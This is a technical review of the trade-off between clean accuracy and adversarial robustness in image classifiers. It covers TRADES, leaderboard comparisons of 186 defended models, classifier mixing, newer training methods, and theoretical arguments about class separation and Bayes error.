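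This matters for the trade-off because a bug can be fixed without lowering accuracy. Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own parameters. It reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from about 40% to 16%, and they cite earlier work in which the method improved robustness to small attacks without lowering clean accuracy. But it didn't make the shared features harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average change of 0.013 (about 3/255) with or without the method, compared with 0.051 (13/255) for an adversarially trained network.

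Another objection is that non-robust features have limited use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these features are of little use to systems that learn from images without labels, and so regard them as shortcuts that suit one way of learning. That may be true, but it doesn't remove the trade-off for classifiers, because a shortcut that predicts the label still raises clean accuracy, and a classifier that gives it up may lose accuracy.

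### Whether photographs resemble the constructed task

A trade-off is unavoidable only if non-robust features carry information about the label that robust features lack. In the constructed task they do, because they indicate the correct label in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. When robust features are enough to determine every label, a classifier can ignore the rest without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe such a task, in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. One reply to Tsipras and colleagues is that photographs are like this too, because pictures of different classes lie much further apart than the perturbation budget.

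Tsipras and colleagues argue that people don't prove a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people make more mistakes than networks on some benchmarks. Networks may do better there because they use patterns that people ignore. Zhao still lists it as an open question whether robust training can avoid losing useful non-robust features.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They also trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell, as in the constructed task. But these were simple classifiers on simple images,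 where single pixels can serve as features.

The evidence from deep networks is less direct. If a larger budget makes more features unusable, training against it should reduce clean accuracy more. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% with adversarial training at 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Mixing unaltered images into the training at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because too little data or too small a network could produce the same pattern.

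Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found similar results when they repeated the random-label experiment on five datasets of small medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on non-robust features reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. These figures are averages over the classes, so common classes don't dominate. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points. On the tissue slides, clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%.

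When Mouton and colleagues added blur, noise and similar corruptions to the images, the adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on four of the five datasets. On corrupted tissue slides, they scored 45.8%, against 24.9% for ordinary networks. A hospital with varied equipment might therefore prefer an adversarially trained network despite its lower clean accuracy. However, Mouton and colleagues didn't try training ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have achieved the same with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

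### A cost that remains with unlimited data

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that robust training lowers accuracy in a setting where a lack of data or capacity cannot be the cause. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. Here, the transformer receives a series of labelled examples followed by one unlabelled input, which it must label without changing its parameters. It is linear, meaning that it leaves out a nonlinear step to make the mathematics manageable.

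In every task, the two classes form overlapping normal distributions with the same spread and opposite centres, μ and −μ. Each new task rotates this arrangement at random. The attacker can change only the unlabelled input, and the size of the change is its ℓ2 length. The theorem assumes this length is smaller than the distance from the origin to either centre, so that the attacker can't remove the difference between the classes.

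Whether there is a cost depends on a number r. The spread of each class has a set of perpendicular axes, each with its own variance, and r counts the different variances among the axes along which the centres differ. The transformer must have at least r layers. Kumano proves that with unlimited tasks and examples, the clean error of the adversarially trained transformer exceeds the lowest possible clean error by

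- zero, if the budget is zero or r = 1;
- a positive constant, if the budget is positive and r is 2 or more.

The most accurate classifier gives axis i a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ, where μᵢ is the centre's position along that axis and λᵢ is the variance. The most robust classifier gives it a weight of μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the budget. If all the variances are equal, adding τ shrinks every weight by the same factor, so both classifiers make the same decisions. If the variances differ, τ shrinks the weights of low-variance axes by a larger factor, and the two classifiers label some inputs differently.

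Suppose two classes differ along two axes, one wide and one narrow. On the wide axis, the class centres are at ±2 and each class has a standard deviation of 2. On the narrow axis, the centres are at ±0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The narrow axis separates the classes much more reliably, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.6 can push an input from one centre past zero on that axis.

| Classifier | Weight of narrow axis relative to wide axis | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
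|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 25 | 99.6% | 46.2% |
| Most robust | 1.3 | 90.6% | 79.6% |

This also helps explain why an ℓ2 attacker had so little effect on the averaging classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where all the weak features have the same variance.

Kumano's theorem applies to a broad family of tasks, but it doesn't establish how large the trade-off is. The size depends on a constant, which is determined by the centres, the variances and the budget, and could be tiny. The classes in these tasks also overlap, so even the most accurate classifier makes mistakes, which may not be true of photographs.

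Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with the usual nonlinear step to tell apart pairs of image classes that they hadn't seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%. This 3.4-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (3.6 points for ordinary training and 3.9 for adversarial training), so the true drop on Caltech-256 may be close to zero.

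## What robust training costs: the TRADES objective and 186 defended classifiers

Kumano's theorem shows that robust training must reduce clean accuracy on certain tasks, but it doesn't give the size of the reduction. Published estimates for photograph classifiers range from almost zero to more than 20 percentage points. Much of that range comes from differences in how heavily the training weights robustness and which undefended classifier is used for comparison.

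### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the mistakes that a classifier makes under attack into two groups. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and the classifier computes a score f(x) whose sign is its answer. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero. An attacker wins on a picture if some permitted change gives it a score with the wrong sign. If the unaltered picture already has the wrong sign, the attacker needs to do nothing. Otherwise the picture starts on the correct side, and the attacker wins only if the boundary lies within the perturbation budget. Every lost picture belongs to exactly one of these groups, so

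robust error = clean error + boundary error

Robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy, and boundary error is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across it. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 12.7% of unaltered pictures and 54.2% of pictures under 20 steps of PGD. The difference, 41.5%, was its boundary error against that attack.

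The identity holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a trade-off, since both errors could be zero. A trade-off arises only if moving the boundary away from some pictures leaves others on the wrong side. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between consecutive intervals of width ε.

| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
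|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In this task the attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, where a different label is correct.

### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues turned the identity into a training method called TRADES. Gradient-based training requires smooth replacements for both errors, because each picture counts as either right or wrong, and a tiny change in the network's parameters usually changes no answers.

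The ordinary training loss works for the clean error, but the boundary error needs a different one. An attacker who changes a correctly labelled picture x into x′ has crossed the boundary if the scores f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs or f(x′) is zero, which means f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. A loss such as max(1 − f(x)·f(x′), 0) is at least 1 whenever this happens. Its average under the worst permitted change to each picture is therefore at least as large as the boundary error, so training that lowers the average also lowers an upper bound on the boundary error.

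Zhang and colleagues proved that the two replacements together give an upper bound on how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible clean error, and that no other bound of this kind is tighter across all tasks. For a network that distinguishes handwritten ones from threes, they found that the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007.

For more than two classes, TRADES minimises the average over the training pictures of

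L(f(x), y) + β · [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

where f(x) now stands for the network's probabilities for all the classes. The term L(f(x), y) rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The term in brackets measures how far an attacker can move the network's output away from its own output on the unaltered picture, whatever the true label is. The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ) sets the balance. With β = 0 this is ordinary training, and with a very large β the network learns to ignore its input. In the striped task, the solution moves from the classifier that follows the stripes to the one that always answers +1.

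Mądry and colleagues' formula has no such weight. TRADES also differs in that its bracketed term doesn't involve the label, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled pictures. In practice, TRADES approximates the maximum with about ten steps of PGD. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the picture, because at the picture itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

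### What each point of robustness costs

Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights. They tested it with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Five of the ten weights show the pattern:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
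| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β at first raises robust accuracy much more than it lowers clean accuracy, but eventually the loss exceeds the gain. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. The best β therefore depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters half of all pictures, β = 2 or 3 gives the most correct answers overall. If the attacker alters one picture in ten, β = 0.1 is the best of the ten values. On MNIST, where the task is easier, raising β from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

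With a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, ordinary training gave 95.3% clean accuracy. TRADES gave 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy at β = 6. TRADES therefore lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 or 10.4 points, depending on β, which the developer chooses.

Mądry and colleagues' model, which has the same architecture, had 87.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy in this comparison. TRADES at β = 1 was better on both, so the older method lost some accuracy without gaining robustness. The ranking of the two TRADES networks depends on the attack. Against L-BFGS, an old and weak attack, the network with β = 1 kept 84.4% accuracy and the one with β = 6 kept 81.6%. An attack that rarely succeeds measures little more than clean accuracy, so the less defended network scores higher.

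### 186 defended models and their undefended counterparts

To measure how much clean accuracy is lost to robust training across the field, Bunzel took all 186 defended models then listed on four tracks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. Each track has its own dataset and perturbation budget. One of the datasets, CIFAR-100, has small pictures like those of CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. For the comparison, called VanillaBench, Bunzel subtracted each defended model's clean accuracy from that of several undefended references. The last four columns give the mean loss in percentage points.

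| Track | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Best undefended model | Median undefended model | Same or similar architecture | Exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

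The mean accuracy loss ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points against an undefended model with a matched architecture, or from 4.0 to 14.0 when only exact matches are counted. Against the best undefended model, it ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 points. This second comparison shows how much accuracy a developer could gain by giving up robustness and choosing any published classifier. But the best undefended model may also have a better architecture or far more training data, so the gap includes those advantages as well as the effect of robust training. The largest gap on CIFAR-10, 54.8 points, belongs to a five-layer network with a mathematical guarantee of its robustness. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% clean accuracy, and no one would expect a five-layer network to reach that with any training method.

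The choice of undefended baseline matters most on ImageNet, where the best undefended model reaches 91.0% accuracy and the median one 82.6%. Using the median instead of the best nearly halves the apparent loss of accuracy. Matching by publication year makes almost no difference, because the best undefended models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 date from 2020 or earlier.

Bunzel could match the architecture exactly for only 90 models and used a similar architecture for another 94. For example, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an undefended WideResNet-70-16, a network with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width, and substituted WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10.

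On CIFAR-100, this substitution seems to have caused an error. Bunzel reports that a defended WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its reference, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 in the same comparison reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The mean loss of 17.5 points is therefore almost certainly too high, and the 14.0 points from exact matches are more reliable, although they come from only ten models.

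Other flaws in the comparison probably make the accuracy loss look too small. Many defended models were trained on extra or computer-generated images, which tend to raise clean accuracy as well, while the matched references for CIFAR mostly come from the original architecture papers. For ImageNet, Bunzel used reference networks trained with the original recipes even where better ones exist. One defended ImageNet model beats its matched reference by 0.39 points, but a better recipe for the undefended network could easily erase that lead.

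Among the defended models, accuracy and robustness tend to rise together. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for the whole track. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 74.9% and 66.6%, and on ImageNet 77.9% and 73.1%. Better data, larger networks and better training methods can improve both, so a comparison between published defences can easily hide how much accuracy each one loses to robust training.

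### The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers

In VanillaBench, the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that adds an operation to a network after adversarial training to remove small variations in each internal feature around its average value. The idea is that these variations contribute little to clean accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them.

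The 75.28% was measured with AutoAttack alone. The operation that removes small variations also blocks the gradients that most attacks need, but an attacker can compute gradients using a smooth substitute for it. This stronger attack later lowered the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranked the model second in April 2026, behind the same network without the extra operation, which had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Under the strongest attack on each model, adding the operation reduced robust accuracy by 0.6 points, although it had appeared to add 1.6 points when the model was tested with AutoAttack alone.

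The same thing happened to two other networks. Adding the operation to an earlier CIFAR-10 record holder appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the stronger attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench gives 42.25% with the operation and 42.66% without it. The newest models on both leaderboards date from 2024.

The identity from Zhang and colleagues shows where progress on CIFAR-10 has come from. All the models in this table are WideResNets, and their robust errors were measured with AutoAttack.

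| Model | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.9% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.1% | 31.8% | 46.9% |
| Leading model, April 2026 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

The original TRADES model lowered the boundary error but raised the clean error. The leading model has lower boundary and clean errors than the original, and its clean error is close to that of the undefended network in the table. It still uses the TRADES loss, with a weight of 5. It differs mainly in having a larger network and training on 300 million synthetic pictures instead of the 50,000 real ones in the standard training set.

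Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained this model after measuring how robustness changes with network size and with the number and quality of synthetic images. Their fitted curves predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computing power go into training. Even getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and better training methods could change the prediction, but the curves suggest that scale alone won't remove the remaining robust error.

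Some of that error comes from altered pictures that no longer fit their original labels. A picture that began as a horse, for example, may no longer look like one. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people altered pictures that had fooled the model, and estimated from this small study that about 10% of altered test pictures have this problem. A budget of 8/255 is too large for these pictures, and, as in the striped task, a classifier that answers as people do will be marked wrong. Such pictures account for perhaps 10 of the leading model's 26 points of robust error.

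On ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy in VanillaBench is 62.12%, from a MeanSparse model with 78.80% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. To limit the compute needed at this scale, the method uses a lightweight form of adversarial training for most of the process and a more compute-intensive form only for a short final stage.

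### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Robust training also sacrifices less accuracy if an ordinary classifier is used where the robust one is unsure. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) noticed in *MixedNUTS* that robust networks are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks, by contrast, can be extremely confident in a wrong answer that an attacker has induced.

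MixedNUTS runs both networks on every picture and averages their outputs, with weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the ordinary one. The ordinary network casts an all-or-nothing vote for its preferred class. Suppose it votes for "cat", while the robust network gives "dog" a probability p and "cat" a smaller probability q. The totals are

- dog: α·p
- cat: α·q + (1 − α)

"Dog" wins if p − q exceeds (1 − α)/α. On CIFAR-100, α is 0.986, so the robust network determines the prediction when its lead is more than about 1.4 percentage points, and the ordinary network determines it otherwise.

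Such a small threshold works because MixedNUTS first transforms the robust network's scores. It pushes low scores towards zero and raises the rest to a power, which widens large leads and shrinks small ones almost to nothing. The transformation has only three adjustable numbers, which Bai and colleagues choose together with α, without retraining either network. They attack the robust network, record its leads, and look for settings that keep the lead above the threshold for about 98.5% of its correct answers under attack, and below it for as many as possible of its mistakes on unaltered pictures.

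Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Robust network | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% / 0% | 93.3% / 71.1% | 95.2% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4% / 0% | 75.2% / 42.7% | 83.1% / 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 86.2% / 0% | 78.9% / 59.6% | 81.5% / 58.5% |

On CIFAR-100, mixing the two networks recovers about half the difference in their clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it recovers a little over a third of the difference. The mixture's clean accuracy is still lower than the ordinary network's, by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, 8.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

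The mixture might only look robust because it is hard to attack. The all-or-nothing vote has no gradient, and the transformation weakens the robust network's gradients. Bai and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a smooth version of the mixture that largely bypassed both obstacles. Under this attack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 41.8%, slightly lower than the 43.0% measured when the attacker had to work through the transformation.

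The ordinary networks had also learned from large additional datasets, so some of the gain may come from the data. To separate the effect of mixing from that of the data, Bai and colleagues mixed two WideResNet-34-10 networks from the TRADES family, one trained with β = 0 and the other with β = 6. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the mixture gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than single networks trained with β between 0 and 6. A single TRADES network as large as the two combined did no better than the smaller one, although its training settings may not have suited its size. Since the mixture is itself a classifier, at least part of the accuracy lost with TRADES at those intermediate values of β is avoidable.

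Because the mixture runs two networks, it needs about 25% more computation per image than the robust network alone on CIFAR-10, and about twice as much on ImageNet.

### Gentler adversarial training

Other methods change the adversarial training itself. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, examined training pictures that a network labels correctly but that lie close to the decision boundary. They counted a picture as close if a change of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could flip its label. They then trained ResNet-18 networks with weaker attacks on either these pictures or the others.

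Weakening the attacks on the close pictures barely affected robust accuracy but changed clean accuracy, which was higher when those pictures were altered slightly than when they were not altered at all. Weakening the attacks on the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. Full-strength attacks on the close pictures therefore seem to complicate the boundary without making the network more robust.

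RAAT attacks the close pictures with a small fixed budget and adds a term to the loss that discourages abrupt changes in the network's output. For each training picture, it makes two variants by ordinary means such as cropping, attacks both and blends the results. The network's output for this blend should match its outputs for the two unattacked variants, blended in the same proportions. The network may therefore respond gradually to an alteration, as long as its final answer stays the same.

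| Training method (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| Cons-AT, an earlier consistency method | 83.4% | 47.7% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% |

RAAT beats plain adversarial training by 0.8 and 1.2 points on the two measures. It beats Cons-AT by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, about as large as the variation between training runs. Most of the loss of accuracy remains, since an undefended ResNet-18 reaches 93.0% in Bunzel's comparison, 9.3 points more than RAAT.

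*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) introduces a still newer method, SAFT, which starts from a transformer trained in the ordinary way. During adversarial training, 5% of the transformer's parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. SAFT identifies these parameters in a short trial run and then changes only them, which is meant to preserve what the network learned from unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, SAFT was more accurate than LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that also trains few parameters, by 3.0 points on clean pictures and 2.8 points under PGD. Under attack, it also matched or beat adversarial training of the whole network.

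However, many of the selected parameters also matter for clean accuracy. When Wang, Ding and Wang set the most important 5% to zero in an adversarially trained network, robust accuracy fell from 43.6% to 3.7% and clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 29.8%. This overlap limits how far the method can separate robustness from clean accuracy.

Extra training images have helped far more than any of these changes to the training method. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with RAAT has 87.5% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy. A network with the same architecture on the RobustBench leaderboard, trained on 20 million synthetic images, has 92.4% and 67.3%, though other differences in its training may explain part of the gain. Its clean accuracy is 3.6 points below the 96.0% of an undefended WideResNet-28-10, compared with 8.5 points for RAAT, which suggests that much of the usual loss in clean accuracy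 comes from having too few examples. On CIFAR-100, the best defended WideResNet-28-10 was trained on 50 million synthetic images and is still 6.9 points less accurate than its undefended counterpart.

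## Image classes far enough apart for both accuracy and robustness

A classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes lie far enough apart. Suppose each input is a single number. Class −1 fills the interval from −2 to −1, class +1 fills the interval from 1 to 2, and an attacker can move an input by up to ε = 0.5. A classifier that answers with the sign of the input is always right, even under attack, because the attacker can't raise an input from class −1 above −0.5 or lower one from class +1 below 0.5.

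Now suppose the classes move towards each other. Each class fills its interval evenly, 90% of inputs belong to class +1, and the classifier labels every input above some boundary as +1.

| Class −1 | Class +1 | Gap | Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| −1.3 to −0.3 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 100% | 96% |
| −1.1 to −0.1 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 100% | 68% |
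| −1.1 to −0.1 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 97% | 92% |

When the gap is smaller than 2ε, which is 1 here, the attacker can move inputs from both classes to the same point, where any label is wrong for one of them. Perfect robustness is then impossible, but there may still be no trade-off. With a gap of 0.6, the boundary at −0.2 gives the highest possible robust accuracy and still labels every unaltered input correctly. With a gap of 0.2, the most robust boundary lies inside class −1, so a classifier must lose some clean accuracy to be as robust as possible.

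### Distances in four image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that photographs are like the first row of the table. They call classes r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. To test this at the usual perturbation sizes, they found the nearest training picture with a different label for every picture in four datasets. SVHN contains photographed digits, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. All distances are ℓ∞, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

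| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In CIFAR-10, for example, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness steps out of 255 in at least one pixel value, while the argument requires a difference of only about 16. To get these figures, Yang and colleagues left out a few pictures that appear under two different labels. One picture in SVHN is labelled both 1 and 5, and three in Restricted ImageNet are labelled both cat and dog. No classifier can be right about both copies, but these cases are too rare to matter.

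### A classifier built from distances

If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is provably both accurate and robust.

1. Let x be a picture of a cat, and let x′ be the same picture after an attack. The attacker can move it by at most ε, so x′ is still within ε of a cat, namely x itself.
2. Let z be any picture from another class. It is more than 2ε from x. The direct distance from x to z can't exceed the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to z, so x′ is more than 2ε − ε = ε from z.
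3. The nearest class to x′ is therefore still "cat", and the rule answers correctly.

This holds for every picture and every permitted change, including no change, so clean and robust accuracy are both 100%. Yang and colleagues also show that the rule can work by comparing scores that change only gradually as the input changes. They conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. In their view, the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed differs from classifying photographs because its classes overlap and its attacker can make changes that are large compared with the distance between classes.

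Applying the rule requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class, including those in the test set. With only the training pictures, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which misclassifies a new picture of a cat if the closest training picture is of a dog. To check that a neural network could at least represent a suitable classifier, Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test pictures. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy.

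These results don't show that the classes are easy to tell apart. Two pictures are far apart in ℓ∞ distance if even one pixel value differs a lot, as it does between almost any two different photographs. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements after assigning the labels at random. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training pictures with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice what the proof requires. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for those randomly labelled pictures too, although nobody could predict the random label of a new picture.

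### Smoothness and generalisation in trained networks

Yang and colleagues considered two explanations for why training does not find such classifiers. The trained networks might change their output too abruptly, or they might fail to apply what they learned to new pictures. To measure abruptness, they searched around each test picture for the alteration that changed the network's output most relative to the alteration's size, then averaged these ratios across the pictures. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under ten steps of PGD. Gradient regularisation penalises networks whose loss changes quickly with the input.

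| Training method | Abruptness | Clean accuracy, training / test | Robust accuracy, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 100% / 93.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Gradient regularisation | 29 | 94.9% / 80.7% | 25.3% / 21.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26 | 99.8% / 83.5% | 93.5% / 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13 | 98.9% / 84.5% | 91.2% / 48.6% |

The most robust networks are also the smoothest, as the theory predicts. But smoothness alone isn't enough, since gradient regularisation produced a network almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one, with half the robust accuracy. The gap between training and test images is more informative. Adversarial training reached 99.8% clean and 93.5% robust accuracy on its training images, and most of its failure came on new ones.

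Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on memorised details. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy, so robust training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Under a stronger attack, robust accuracy was lower, but dropout improved it by a similar amount. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where TRADES with β = 6 gained 3.7 points of robust accuracy but only 0.2 points of clean accuracy, and remained 9 points less accurate than an ordinary network.

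On MNIST, robust training did not reduce clean accuracy at the small perturbation budget of 0.1. The larger of two networks had 99.6% clean accuracy with TRADES and 99.5% with ordinary training, and TRADES raised its robust accuracy from 86.0% to 98.7%.

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy and suggest better architectures and ways of training. Their measurements show that the CIFAR-10 networks generalise poorly, but having too few training images could equally explain this. The leading CIFAR-10 model, trained on 300 million synthetic images, loses only a little clean accuracy, which fits either explanation better than it fits an unavoidable trade-off.

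Even if a good classifier exists, we may not be able to learn it or fit it in a network of reasonable size. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) proves that even when the classes are separated, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that the network may have to be enormous, but notes that real pictures may have structure that makes the problem easier.

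### When the classes overlap

Yang and colleagues measured distances in samples of images, and adding images to a sample can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. They accept this, but argue that very close images from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

There is some evidence that the classes do overlap. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) cites a relabelling study in which people gave uncertain labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 pictures. A blurred animal may be either a cat or a dog, but the dataset gives it only one label. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) estimate that such uncertainty limits certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 67.49% at a budget of 2/255. Certified means that there is a proof, for each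 picture counted, that no permitted change alters the answer.

This ceiling is probably too low. It is meant to apply to any classifier, but the leading model on RobustBench kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the budget the ceiling assumes. Both figures can be right only if AutoAttack misses a great many changes that would fool the model. Label uncertainty also does not seem to limit clean accuracy much, since the best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%.

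Suppose the classes do overlap. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a limit on how far robustness can then move the decision boundary. They compare two classifiers for a task with two classes:

- The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible clean error. It gives each input the label that is more likely there.
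- The adversarial classifier has the lowest possible robust error at budget ε.

Both are chosen from all possible ways of dividing the inputs into two regions, not just those that some particular network can represent. Morris and colleagues measure the difference by Hausdorff distance. This is the farthest that any point of one classifier's "+1" region lies from the other's "+1" region. Within any bounded part of the input space,

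- distance ≤ C·√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners;
- distance ≤ C·ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

The constant C depends on the task but not on the budget ε. Dividing the budget by 100 therefore divides the limit by 10 when there are corners and by 100 when there are none.

The difference comes from how much robustness a classifier gains by shortening its boundary. An attacker can change the classifier's output on inputs within about ε of the boundary, so a shorter boundary leaves fewer inputs exposed. In two dimensions, cutting off the tip of a corner to a depth r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers robust error by about ε·r. It also adds about r³ of error, because the cut-off area is proportional to r² and one label is more likely than the other there by only an amount proportional to r. The two effects balance when r is about √ε. On a smooth curve,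 such as a circle, the whole boundary has to move inwards. This again lowers robust error by about ε·r, but it adds about r² of error, so the effects balance when r is about ε.

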